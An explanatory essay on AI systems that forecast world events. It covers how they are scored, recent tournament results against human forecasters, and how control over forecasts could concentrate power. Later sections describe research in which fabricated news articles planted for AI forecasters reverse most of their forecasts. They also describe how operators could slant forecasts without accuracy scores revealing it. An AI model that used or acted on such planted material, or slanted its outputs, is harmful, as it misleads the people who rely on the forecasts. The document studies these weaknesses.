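# AI systems that forecast world events, control over knowledge, and human agency

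## The argument and the terms it uses

An AI forecaster is an AI system, usually a language model with research tools, that gives probabilities for future events, such as whether a ceasefire will hold until spring, which party will win an election, or where a central bank will set its interest rate. Governments and companies have long paid people for such judgements. AI forecasters are now nearly as accurate as the best of those people. A few companies and governments own these systems or buy their forecasts.

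Some writers worry that if most people take their picture of the future from a handful of systems, whoever runs those systems will influence what people expect and, through that, what they decide. In the extreme case, people would stop directing their own affairs even though no one had taken a decision from them by force. The philosopher Carissa Véliz has written a book about the power that prediction confers.

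The worry is about forecasts of events that affect many people. Software that scores a loan applicant also makes a prediction, but it decides one person's case, and that person learns the result and can often ask for a review. A probability that a large bank will fail reaches ministers, investors and depositors at the same time, and none of them has an obvious place to appeal. Forecasts of public events are easier to check than loan scores, though. The outcome is public, so anyone who kept the forecast can compare the two, whereas a rejected applicant never gets to show that she would have repaid.

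### How an AI forecaster works, and how to mark one

Someone gives the system a question with a deadline and a rule for settling it, such as whether a certain country will hold a general election before 1 July. A language model's training text stops at some date, so an answer based on that text alone would be out of date. Developers therefore run the model inside a scaffold, a program that directs its searches, splits its work and combines its answers. The model writes search queries, and the scaffold fetches recent news and data and passes the useful parts back. The model then looks for a base rate (how often governments in this position call early elections), lists what makes the present case unusual, and states a probability. Many scaffolds repeat this several times and take the average or median, because results vary between runs. Some developers also adjust the final number based on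 the system's past record, for instance by moving it away from 50% if earlier forecasts were too close to 50%. A customer who sees only the final percentage can't tell which sources, model and adjustment people chose.

One outcome can't show that a forecast of 80% was right or wrong, so forecasters are scored over many questions, usually with the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25 whatever happens.

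A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Good calibration alone doesn't make a forecaster useful. Suppose 50 of 100 events happen. A forecaster who says 50% every time is perfectly calibrated and gets a Brier score of 0.25, where lower is better. Another forecaster says 80% for half of the events, 40 of which happen, and 20% for the other half, 10 of which happen. That forecaster is also perfectly calibrated but scores 0.16, because the forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones.

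If an event's true probability is *p* and the forecaster says *f*, the expected Brier score is (*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). The second term is uncertainty that the forecaster can't reduce without better information. The first term is zero only when *f* equals *p*, so a forecaster who wants a good score should report an honest belief. But the penalty for dishonesty is the square of the distortion, so a small distortion barely worsens the expected score.

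### Authority, agency and ordinary reliance

A source has epistemic authority when people accept its statements without checking the reasons themselves. Deference means adopting such a source's judgement in place of one's own, wholly or in part. For example, a minister who thinks a coup is 40% likely, reads a forecast of 70% and settles on 55% has deferred halfway.

In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026), Marchal, Chan and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google Research start from the philosopher John Hardwig's 1985 point that nobody has the time or ability to master every subject, so everyone depends on the testimony of scientists, journalists and other experts. They list forecasting among the roles that AI systems may take over, and expect these forecasters to mediate how the public understands coming events. They also lean towards the view that a source can deserve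 trust without understanding anything, as long as it reliably tracks the truth. On that view, a person who ignores an AI forecaster with a long, excellent record merely because it is a machine is making a mistake.

Human agency is people's ability to form their own aims, choose among real options and affect what happens. Marchal and colleagues describe agency more generally as acting on one's surroundings to reach goals, given one's beliefs about those surroundings. Forecasts influence those beliefs. A farmer who expects frost covers her crop, so an accurate forecast of frost lets her save the harvest, and a false one leads her to waste a night's work even though nobody ordered her to do it. Better forecasts therefore ordinarily add to agency, which is the strongest objection to the claim that AI forecasters reduce it. Anyone who makes that claim has to explain why better forecasts would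 not have their usual effect.

A distinction that the same paper takes from the philosophers Hanna Gunn and Michael Lynch partly explains this. Epistemic agency in the narrow sense is the capacity to question and revise one's own beliefs. In the broad sense, it includes shaping what a whole community knows and counts as evidence. People who defer on a question exercise less narrow agency, usually for good reason. The operator of a forecaster that millions consult gains a great deal of broad agency.

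The other part is reversibility. A patient relies on a doctor, but can get a second opinion, refuse the treatment or change doctors, and medical schools keep training people who can catch the doctor's errors. By contrast, a hypothetical finance ministry closes its forecasting unit and buys AI forecasts instead. In the first year it could rehire the analysts. Ten years later they have retired, no one has trained successors, the budget rules refer to the purchased forecasts by name, and every rival supplier has left the market. Throughout that decade the ministry was only relying on an expert, but by the end it could not easily stop. Marchal and colleagues call the loss of ability involved "cognitive deskilling".

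For most institutions, "very hard to undo" would be more accurate than "cannot be undone". Lost skill alone does not justify the stronger phrase. *Extreme power concentration*, a guide by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, gives three reasons why power held through AI might last. If machines do all the economic and military work, people have no labour to withhold, so strikes and uprisings lose their force. AI systems could carry a ruler's values forward after the ruler's death. A single worldwide power would also face no foreign rival. All three reasons assume far more automation than forecasting alone involves.

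### The argument in five steps

The argument needs five claims, and each of them could be false.

1. AI forecasters become more accurate than people on questions that matter to large decisions. Otherwise there is little reason to prefer them. The systems might level off at human standard, or do well on questions with clear answers and near deadlines while failing on rare upheavals, where few past cases exist to learn from or to score. The 2026 Metaculus Cup, a tournament that AI systems and people both entered, tests the accuracy claim.

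2. Few parties control the accurate systems. Competition could defeat this claim: 80,000 Hours concedes that a market with many leading AI companies might put equally good systems in many hands. The number of brands may mislead, though. Several suppliers can rent one underlying model, and separately built models can share the same errors, a state known as epistemic monoculture. Tracing a commercial forecast from the model maker to the customer bears on who holds control, and a comparison of errors across models bears on how many independent opinions there are.

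3. Users defer. Accuracy doesn't guarantee this, since people can distrust good advice, or consult it and then do what they had planned. Experiments on how people treat AI predictions test the claim for individuals. RYAN, a Soviet computer model for predicting nuclear attack, tests it inside a state.

4. Controllers can slant the forecasts or withhold them, and get away with it. Here the arithmetic of the Brier score is discouraging. Take an operator who reports 70% where the honest figure is 60%, on one question in twenty. Each slanted forecast adds an expected 0.1² = 0.01, so the average over all questions worsens by 0.0005. Luck alone moves an average over a few hundred questions by around a hundredth, some twenty times as much. Withholding leaves no trace at all in the score, because nobody marks a forecast that only the owner saw. A model of a bank run adds a further difficulty: a published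 forecast can help to bring about what it predicts, so a good record is weaker evidence of honesty than it looks.

5. People lose the ability to decide otherwise. This is the claim about agency proper, and it can fail even if the other four hold, provided that institutions keep their own analysts, rival sources and the legal right to overrule the number. RYAN bears on this too, as a case of officials living with a warning system's output. Weather services are the most useful comparison on the other side, because whole societies have relied on their forecasts for generations, and those services are now adopting AI models.

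An 80,000 Hours guide gives an invented example that combines most of these claims. By 2032, a company called Apex AI supplies the systems that advise a powerful American government council. The president proposes to block the company's merger with a competitor. Economic models produced for the council predict that blocking it would cause a collapse and let China pull ahead, so he drops the plan. He keeps all his legal powers but has lost access to any forecast that the company did not shape, and less advanced systems cannot detect the slant. The guide adds that such bias could also arise unintentionally, through training that nobody examined for this danger.

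The argument as a whole is less likely to be true than any one of its claims. For illustration, if each of the five claims had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true would be 0.8⁵, or about 33%. A person can therefore find every step plausible and still reasonably doubt the conclusion. 80,000 Hours treats interference with what people know as one of three routes to extreme concentration of power, along with outright seizures of power and economic dominance. It calls this route the least studied and thinks it probably wouldn't be enough on its own. But the early steps can do harm even if the last one never happens. For example, a slanted forecast that moves a market costs somebody money, even if every trader was free to ignore it.

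### How experts rank the loss of agency

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) provides the best available evidence on how seriously specialists take the end state. It reports a Delphi study, a survey in several rounds in which anonymous experts see each other's answers and reasons and may then revise their own. The study had 272 participants from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025. Participants considered 24 risks from AI, including "loss of human agency and autonomy".

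MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the public summary of the study, defines that risk as "Delegating key decisions to AI, or AI making decisions that diminish human control". As a result, people may feel disempowered, become less able to shape a fulfilling life, or grow mentally feeble. The definition fits forecasting imperfectly, because a forecaster only supplies a belief and a person makes the decision. It covers forecasting only where people defer so heavily to the forecaster that accepting its number amounts, in practice, to making the decision.

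For each risk within their expertise, participants divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to September 2030. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy. They did this once assuming that governments and companies carry on as now, and once assuming that they take pragmatic, cost-effective precautions.

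Loss of agency came outside the top five on both of the study's main rankings. The five risks with the highest expected severity under present practice were dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralization and false information. False information averaged 3.44 on the five-point scale, so loss of agency scored no higher than that. For the other ranking, all participants named up to three risks that concerned them most, and between 21.6% and 26.8% of them named each of the top five. With precautions in place, the panel put the chance of catastrophe from loss of agency between 5% and 10%. All 24 risks stayed at 5% or more, and only five others stayed above 10%. Nearly half the panel (127 of 272) claimed expertise in loss of agency.

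The modest rank is weaker evidence against the argument than it seems, for two reasons. First, the severity scale had ten columns of harm, including deaths, money, civil rights and democratic norms, but none for harm to people's ability to decide. Second, Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that participants could picture the scale's thresholds more easily for security disasters than for gradual social change. Overreliance on AI, a separate entry close to the deference step, came eighth among top concerns but twentieth by severity, which shows how far the scale can diverge from people's worries.

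The taxonomy also separates loss of agency from power centralization, which the argument links. Power centralization means the concentration of power in those who own or have access to strong AI systems. It ranked fourth by severity and second among concerns. Its estimated chance of catastrophe was 18% under present practice (95% interval 12.1% to 24.8%) and 11% with precautions. One participant linked the two risks unprompted, imagining people who hand more and more decisions to tools from the same two companies and think less critically as a result, while the owners gain influence. Another chose loss of agency as a top concern because society may come to depend on AI systems too heavily to "just turn it off".

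The participants, however, were specialists in AI risk, many of whom volunteered, and they may worry more than their colleagues do. They had no measured record as forecasters. Saeri and colleagues note earlier research in which domain experts gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than did superforecasters, people whose forecasts have been measurably and repeatedly more accurate than most people's. The panel's percentages are themselves forecasts of public events, and nobody can give them a Brier score before late 2030.

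## AI forecasters against humans in the 2026 Metaculus Cup

Metaculus, the American company that runs the Metaculus Cup, has a website where anyone can assign probabilities to public events. On 5 September 2026, an AI system won the Cup for the first time, the Hindustan Times reported. AI systems also came second and fifth, and humans came third and fourth.

The Cup only partly supports the claim that AI forecasters become more accurate than people. Together with two larger comparisons, it suggests that the best AI systems now do about as well as the best human forecasters on well-defined questions that resolve within months. Nobody has yet shown that AI systems do clearly better, or that they do as well on the questions a government most needs to answer.

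### How the Cup works

Metaculus holds a Cup each season, with about fifty questions and a four-month horizon. In summer 2026, hundreds of entrants had to judge whether an American state or EU country would restrict data-centre development, whether a hantavirus outbreak would affect at least five people who had not been passengers on the ship MV Hondius, and how much Brent crude oil would cost.

Entrants can change their forecasts as news arrives. Metaculus scores them on how close they were to the eventual answer and for how long, so a good forecast in week one earns more than the same forecast in week twelve. This favours steady attention, and a bot can reread the news on all fifty questions every morning, which few people with jobs will do. Some of the AI systems' success may therefore come from checking the news more often instead of from better judgement.

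The winning bot belonged to Jeffrey Liang, a self-described polymath in Texas. He estimates that he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it, and he beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million combined. A good scaffold is apparently cheap to build, although the language models it uses are expensive to build.

AI forecasters rose quickly to first place in the Cup. Mantic, a British start-up, reached the top ten in 2025. Around that time, people disagreed widely about when AI would match top human forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* quoted the statistician Nate Silver, who expected it to take 10 to 15 years, and the economist Tyler Cowen, who expected one or two. In spring 2026, humans took the first two places in the Cup and a bot from Preseen, another start-up, came third. Metaculus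 forecasters then gave a 15% chance that a bot would win in the summer, according to *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 post by the blogger Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten.

With only fifty questions, luck can affect the rankings a lot. Midway through the summer, Alexander found only four of the spring's top ten (two people and two AI systems) in the top ten again, and one of Preseen's bots had dropped to fortieth. As more bots enter, it also becomes more likely that one of them will finish first by chance. The human entrants weren't necessarily the world's best forecasters, either. Telling the Future, a newsletter whose author works with Preseen and so has a reason to promote such results, describes them as closer to exhibition matches than to strict head-to-head contests.

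### A stricter match against professionals

Metaculus also runs FutureEval, a series of tournaments between bots and its Pro Forecasters, whom it picked for their track records. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* covers 173 bots that forecast on 297 questions between January and April 2026. Ten Pros answered 99 of the same questions, and Metaculus hid their answers so that bots could not copy them. It then chose the ten bots that had done best on the other questions and compared their combined forecast with the Pros'.

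All these questions concerned events that had not yet happened. Developers often test their systems on past events instead, giving them old news and hiding the outcome, but information about the outcome can leak in. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of eleven Metaculus analyses, cites this risk as grounds for distrusting earlier claims that AI had beaten superforecasters.

The score is the difference between the logarithms of the probabilities that the two teams gave to the actual outcome, multiplied by 100. Zero means equal performance, and a negative score means that the Pros did better. If the Pros gave the true outcome of a yes-or-no question 70%, a score of −20 means that the bots gave it about 57%, and a score of −1.25 means about 69%.

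| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | roughly −6.5 to 6 (worked out from the p-value) |

The bots showed no clear improvement over the first four seasons, then nearly caught up with the Pros. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, reports a Pro lead far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). Four of the ten Pros still beat every bot individually, down from nine of ten in the spring. Adding more bots to the bot team didn't help. A team of all 274 scored −12.08 because the weaker bots lowered its score.

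In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI might pass the Pros by mid-2027. The bots have already matched or nearly matched the Pros, but they haven't passed them. This is broadly consistent with the Cup result, since the Cup had different human competitors and rewarded forecasters for being right early.

### What parity on ForecastBench means

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were "statistically indistinguishable" from superforecasters. Superforecasters are a demanding standard. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts in the relevant fields did no better overall than superforecasters on 38 near-term questions from a 2022 tournament.

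ForecastBench is the institute's continuing test of AI forecasting. Half of its questions are "dataset questions", which a program generates from sources such as share prices, economic statistics and records of armed conflict. The other half are "market questions" from forecasting sites and prediction markets, where the price of a bet on an event serves as its probability. AI systems matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May 2026. By July, a system from the British start-up Cassi ranked above them on market questions, which more often require judgement about one-off events.

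The institute tested whether the overall difference in accuracy could be due to chance. It calculated a p-value of 0.41 for Cassi. If Cassi and the superforecasters were equally accurate, luck alone would produce a gap at least that large, in that direction, about 41% of the time. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16.

A high p-value means that the data can't distinguish two forecasters, not that they are equal, and there is little data on humans. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) reanalysed the market questions and counted only 57 with both a superforecaster prediction and a known outcome. On average, the superforecasters' Brier score was 0.0173 better than the market's, and Cassi's, on other questions, was 0.0220 better. These margins differ by 0.0047, and the 95% interval around each is about seven times as wide as that difference, so Cassi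 could be well ahead of the superforecasters or somewhat behind. The institute describes its results as more consistent with parity than with AI outperforming people.

The humans also made their forecasts in July 2024, on different questions from the newer AI systems. To compare the two groups, the institute adjusts scores for question difficulty. On a market question, it subtracts the market's Brier score from the forecaster's. If the market gave 80% to something that happened (a score of 0.04) and the forecaster gave 90% (0.01), the adjusted score is −0.03, and lower is better. The institute warns that its extrapolation from 2024 grows less reliable with time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

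Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* criticises the comparison on this point. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a stake in the answer. It objects that the superforecasters in 2024 worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally argue in teams and revise as news comes in. Randomised trials have found that teams forecast better than individuals. Good Judgment also objects that some "market questions", such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, depend more on a climate database than on judgement.

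Its most damaging complaint is that entrants can copy the market price, which ForecastBench shows them. The forecasts of one model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. Dominus therefore checked how many entries beat the market. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. This count is a little harsh, because the scoring uses the price on the day forecasts were due, while entrants saw a price from ten days earlier. But three quarters of the entries on the leaderboard did no better than they would have by submitting that older price.

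On an index where answering 50% every time scores 50 points, ForecastBench's own simple models scored 51.5 without the market price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price would have scored 70.9. The superforecasters, who had also seen the prices, scored 75.6 and Cassi scored 76.6, so both appear to add something to the price. Still, much of the skill in these scores comes from the people who set the prices. Nobody knows how well AI systems would forecast if they replaced those people and no longer had their prices to use.

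### Why trading profits are weaker evidence

Some developers cite trading returns instead. Theo Summer, a co-founder of Preseen, turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. The Hindustan Times ranks this as the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history. FutureSearch, the start-up that came fifth in the Cup, made 6% on a $100,000 portfolio between June and September.

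Luck and selection could explain more of this than they seem to. Turning $35 into $1.94 million takes just under sixteen doublings. If a million people each bet everything they had on sixteen fair coin tosses in a row, about fifteen would win all sixteen. Summer presumably didn't bet like that, and a bot that spreads small bets over hundreds of markets depends much less on luck. But developers who lost money have no reason to announce it, so the known cases are a biased sample.

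Speed also helps AI systems profit from prediction markets. Astral Codex Ten points out that plenty of people can beat these markets, but they need hours to find each mispriced bet and can put in only a few thousand dollars before the price corrects. An AI system can search for such bets all week. The trader told Alexander that the $35 feat couldn't be repeated because his AI had already taken the easy profits. Such a profit shows that the bot beat whoever was on the other side of the bet, often on a neglected question, but not that it forecasts better than a superforecaster.

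Much of the evidence comes from people selling the product. At a conference, one founder told Alexander that his company was beating the stock market by 25%. Alexander believed him, but readers can't check the company's accounts, whereas in a tournament they can at least see which entrants did badly.

### Questions that tournaments leave out

A minister usually needs to know what will happen if she raises a tax or sends troops. The simplest forecast of this kind is a conditional one, which gives the probability of one event if another happens. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such questions in about 2025, the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary ones, as Astral Codex Ten reported in November 2026. Experts at the institute expected gradual improvement and thought that the systems still trailed top superforecasters. The company Cassi disagrees. It is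 confident in its conditional forecasts and already sells them to institutions, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 461*. No published test yet supported that confidence, and the institute was still preparing one.

Even a perfect conditional forecast can mislead. Suppose voters throw out governments when the economy is weak. Then "if the opposition wins, unemployment will probably be high next year" may be true even though the opposition does nothing to raise it, because the weak economy causes both the win and the unemployment. The minister or voter needs a causal forecast of how much the outcome would change if only the election result changed.

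One approach is to include the other influences in the forecast. Ten yes-or-no factors, such as whether there is a war or a recession, make 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. An AI system could forecast all of them, which no human team would do, and then compare cases that differ only in who won. At least one company tries something similar. The approach can work only if someone thought of the right factors, and there is normally nothing to check the answer against, because nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise.

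The Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a free clone of the strategy game *Civilization*, to address this problem. Rival states in the game trade, negotiate and fight. In an invented example, researchers save a game and ask an AI forecaster how likely Rome is to be at war fifty turns later. They then play on from the saved game many times, and war breaks out in 40% of runs. For a conditional forecast, they look only at the runs in which Rome formed an alliance, and find war in 60% of them, since threatened states seek allies. For a causal forecast, they reload the saved game, impose the alliance, change nothing else, and find war in 45% of runs. A good forecaster should answer 60% to the conditional question and estimate that the alliance itself adds about five points. A forecaster that estimates twenty points has confused correlation with cause.

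Accuracy may drop in a similar way in the game and in the world as questions go from ordinary to conditional to causal. Nobody expects the scores themselves to carry over, because a game is much simpler than the world. The similarity is still a guess, but if it holds, the game would give a first measurement of this drop, which tournaments can't measure.

The Cup also covers only four months, while a pension fund or a defence ministry plans for decades. In 2015 the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead about as reliably as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days ahead, which shows how quickly reliability declines even for talented people. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at Mantic, thinks that humans still have an edge over periods of years. He may be right, but competent AI forecasters are too new for anyone to have tested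 them rigorously over such periods.

Oddly, top human forecasters and AI systems have both underestimated AI progress year after year. In summer 2026 they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics, within the year, and Astral Codex Ten lists this among their failures. The 15% chance of a bot winning the Cup may be another small example. But even a calibrated forecaster's 5% events happen one time in twenty, and if progress in different areas of AI is correlated, several misses may count as a single miss rather than as independent ones.

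The less comforting explanation is that the usual method of starting from a base rate fails when a field keeps accelerating. According to the institute's experts, telling an AI system to assume fast progress doesn't help, because the system just raises all its AI-related probabilities without working through the consequences. So an AI system that matches superforecasters could be making the same mistake they make, on a question that may matter enormously to governments.

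### How much better could they get?

AI forecasters will level off near the best humans if world events are mostly unpredictable beyond the level those humans have reached. Daniel Reeves, who co-wrote a 2010 study of prediction markets, makes this case. The study compared markets with simple statistical models that used little more than teams' past results for sport, and the number of screens and search traffic for films. The markets' typical error was only 3% smaller than the models' for sport and 6% smaller for box-office takings. If people with money at stake can barely improve on a crude model, perhaps the remaining error is due to chance and no amount of intelligence will remove it.

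In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Alexander puts 70% on AI going far beyond the best humans. He argues that sports leagues deliberately make matches hard to predict, using salary caps and drafts to keep teams even, because nobody would watch otherwise. In the sports data, skilled forecasters improved on a constant 50% forecast by 0.04 Brier points. On Metaculus, where most questions concern politics and world affairs, the Pros improved on it by 0.13, so skill seems to help more in forecasting world events than sports.

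Alexander then estimates how much further forecasting might improve, using past advances as guides. He supposes the best AI will improve on the best humans by as much as markets improved on simple models, or by as much as an elite team called Samotsvety improved on ordinary superforecasters. His most generous guide is chess, where programs can now give top players a handicap of more than two pawns. If a prediction market gave events that will in fact happen a 50% chance, he estimates that the best possible AI would give them 54%, 56% or 62% on average, depending on the guide.

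If such an AI is also calibrated, 62% corresponds to a Brier score of 0.19 on these questions and 54% to 0.23, compared with the market's 0.25. Over a few hundred questions, the larger gain would be obvious and the smaller one easy to miss, but even the smaller gain would be very valuable to anyone who bets or bargains on many such questions.

These figures deserve little weight as predictions. Alexander calls parts of them napkin maths and says he relied on AI for some of it, Samotsvety's record comes from its own website, and it is unclear why results from chess should apply to elections. Alexander also had an AI system repeat the 2010 study with modern sports markets. It reported almost the same results as Reeves's, though he couldn't verify its work. His reply does rebut the narrow claim that the sports and film results set a limit for politics, but it doesn't establish where the limit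 for politics is. A plateau near the human level would weaken the worry about AI forecasters, since people could still check the machines' work against their own, but it wouldn't remove the worry, because influence may depend on more than accuracy.

### Does anyone listen to good forecasts?

Governments and companies have had access to superforecasters for years but have mostly not used them. They may ignore good AI forecasts too, in which case the argument that control over forecasts affects human agency would fail, because the forecasts would not influence decisions.

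Telling the Future offers an explanation for the neglect. The probability of a single event is useful to academics who study accuracy, but someone making a decision also needs to know why the event is likely, what would change the odds, and how the alternatives compare. A finance minister who learns that a rival has a 35% chance of winning an election, for example, still doesn't know what to put in the budget. Someone also has to choose the right question, which can be the hardest part.

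The newsletter's author thinks AI could change this, partly by lowering the cost. Human superforecasters can charge more than $10,000 and take a week over a question, so hardly anyone can afford to explore twenty alternatives with them. FutureSearch's system took five minutes and $8 to answer a question from Astral Codex Ten about whether the rate of colds would halve by 2040. It estimated a 7% chance, citing 212 sources and listing reasons that included the more than 200 viruses that cause colds and the low appeal of a daily nasal spray. Preseen's system estimated 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said 5–10%. A user can follow up immediately with a softer target or a later date. Toby Shevlane, Mantic's co-founder, says in The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* that the newest systems can also propose questions.

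This reply is plausible, and it means the argument no longer depends on AI forecasters becoming more accurate than people. If an AI forecast is roughly as good as a human one and costs a thousandth as much, a ministry has a reason to switch. Giving reasons for a forecast makes it easier to question but also more persuasive, and a busy reader won't open 212 sources to check them.

Cheap forecasts may still go unused, because officials neglect forecasts partly for reasons other than price. They may dislike a record that shows how often they were wrong, or they may want support for a decision they have already made. AI forecasts don't obviously fix either problem.

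There are early signs that people are using AI forecasts. Hedge funds are the quickest buyers, and Mantic has worked for the British government. Bright Line Watch, a group of academics who monitor American democracy, now publishes forecasts and the reasons for them from Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch alongside experts' forecasts (*July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales*, 2026). Metaculus has released Autocast, a tool that will forecast almost any question a user types in. In *A New AI Forecasting Tool, BAAJA, and Spanish Elections*, Hanania used it to estimate the chance of a war between the United States and China. There is much less evidence that a forecast changed what somebody did. Shevlane, who would benefit from claiming more, told The Straits Times only that AI forecasting is probably having "a small impact" on financial markets, because some of his customers use it when they trade.

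## Who controls an AI forecast, from the model maker to the customer

Scott Alexander asked how likely American respiratory infections were to halve by 2040. FutureSearch's system estimated 7%, close to Preseen's 8.8% and the human superforecaster's 5–10%. Alexander chose the question because some Silicon Valley philanthropists had started Intercept, a project to end such infections, according to Astral Codex Ten.

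Nobody can score these numbers before 2040. Until then, a donor who uses the 7% to decide whether to support the project has to trust the people who helped produce it. The maker of the language model, the owner of the scaffold, the sellers of data, the person who worded the question and the customer could each have changed the number that reached the donor. So could a stranger who planted false news for the system to read. Nothing suggests that anyone did, and few people would gain from distorting a forecast about colds. But the same kinds of parties help produce forecasts of wars and elections, which many people would gain from distorting.

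The system's explanation shows where a distortion could enter. Within two minutes, the system had started three subagents (copies of the model that each work on part of a question) and read 16 websites. It then described success as a chain of requirements. Scientists would have to succeed where 50 years of vaccine research have failed. The project would have to bring a product to market in time, on a budget of less than $500 million. People would have to use a nasal spray regularly against a mild illness, or pay to clean the air in their buildings. Someone would also have to measure the fall in colds, although the United States doesn't routinely count them and the pandemic distorted the figures for recent years.

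The system didn't publish a probability for each requirement, but suppose it gave each of the four a 51% chance, assuming the earlier ones were met. Multiplying them gives a forecast of about 7%. If someone raised each to 61%, the forecast would double to about 14%. A reader would find it hard to object to any of the four changes, since nobody knows whether the chance that people will use a nasal spray is nearer 51% or 61%.

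### The model maker and the scaffold owner

Forecasting start-ups mostly build on other companies' language models. Mantic adapts models from other laboratories, according to CNA's *AI startup Mantic raises $25 million for superhuman forecasting* (2026). Dan Schwarz, FutureSearch's chief executive, describes his company similarly in *AI Superforecasters Are Here*, an edited interview from The Transcript Desk.

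The model maker's training affects which sources a model gives weight to, what it treats as normal and which questions it refuses to answer. If the maker changed how a model handles one subject, every forecaster built on that model could inherit the change. A start-up that builds on the model would quickly notice a general drop in quality. FutureSearch, for example, tested Anthropic's model Claude Fable within 24 hours of its release, using past events. But such a test would probably miss a change that affected a handful of political questions.

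Some start-ups combine models from different companies, which offers some protection against a slant in any one of them. If three models each answer the whole question and the scaffold takes the median, one slanted model can't move the result outside the range of the other two answers. But the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes systems in which different models investigate different parts of a question. A slanted model could then distort the part it handles, unless the others caught the error when they debated the answer.

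A model maker or a government can also withdraw a model. In 2026, the American government used an export control to temporarily cut off access to Claude Fable, and its users noticed immediately. A start-up that loses access to a model can switch to another, although its forecasts may get worse.

The scaffold's owner decides what the system searches for, how many times it runs and how it turns the results into one number. Schwarz estimates that more than 80% of the work of forecasting is research into the present. A customer can check much of that research, because the system lists its sources. FutureSearch keeps secret how its system gets from the facts to a probability. It has a good commercial reason, since Metaculus once estimated that a good scaffold was worth nine months of progress in the underlying models. But the owner could also change a forecast most easily at this step, for example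 from 7% to 14%.

A company that owns a forecasting system and holds shares or bets could profit by selling forecasts that push their price up. FutureSearch bets on its own forecasts. Nothing suggests that it sells forecasts to move prices, and it displays a live stock portfolio, which gives outsiders some chance to spot a conflict of interest that private trades would hide.

FutureSearch is also starting to let each new forecast draw on a shared store of earlier ones, including customers' forecasts. Schwarz expects this to improve all of them, but it could also spread a mistake or a deliberate slant from one forecast to many. He saw a similar problem when he combined 33 smaller forecasts to predict how the Claude Fable ban would end. In practically every scenario, Americans regained access before foreigners, but in fact everyone regained it at the same time. Schwarz suspects that his scenarios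 shared an error, though he may just have been unlucky, and he still hasn't found where his reasoning went wrong. An outsider would have a much harder time finding a deliberate slant in somebody else's system.

### Private data and planted news

Mantic gives its system paywalled specialist datasets. The sellers decide what the data contains, who may buy it and when to update it. Suppose a private database of drug trials showed that the most promising cold treatment had failed. An honest forecaster with access might give a probability of 4%, while an equally honest one without access might give 7%. A member of the public can open a news article that the system cites but can't open the database, and is even less likely to notice that the seller left something out.

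Some data owners also sell forecasts. The London Stock Exchange Group (LSEG) uses its exclusive Reuters News Archive to produce economic forecasts, according to its *Global Macro Forecasts xtech factsheet*. Other data reaches AI models through private contracts. In November 2026 VerticalScope, which runs a network of online communities, announced that it would supply their content to two leading AI laboratories, but didn't name them or disclose the price. It may also earn fees based on how much its content contributes to AI answers, which would give it a reason to want its material used even when better evidence exists.

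Outsiders can influence a forecast by publishing false news. In *One Fabrication Is Enough*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) showed five advanced models a single fabricated news report, which reversed 74% to 82% of the forecasts that had pointed the other way. A genuine article in the same position had only a third of the effect, so the models weren't simply reacting to having more to read.

They also rebuilt two leading commercial systems from published descriptions and let the copies search a news archive. The copies search widely, which normally helps them, and they found the fabricated report in about 90% of runs. Between 22% and 74% of opposing forecasts then reversed, depending on the system and the subject. The real products may have protections that the copies lacked, so these figures are better evidence of a weakness in the design than of what would happen to a paying customer.

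A famous publisher's name doesn't seem to give an article more influence over the models' forecasts. *The Corroboration Illusion* (Lu and Zhang, 2026) reports a similar test with smaller models on 500 questions whose outcomes were known. Fabricated articles moved the forecasts by about the same amount whether the label named a major news agency or an obscure website.

Accuracy scores can miss this kind of interference, because false news sometimes pushes a forecast towards what later happens. In Zhang and Stadie's test, average accuracy barely changed. Lu and Zhang found that pushing every forecast against the system's original view worsened its Brier score from 0.18 to 0.37, a change that would be easy to notice. But pushing every forecast towards "no" slightly improved the score, because only 15% of the events happened.

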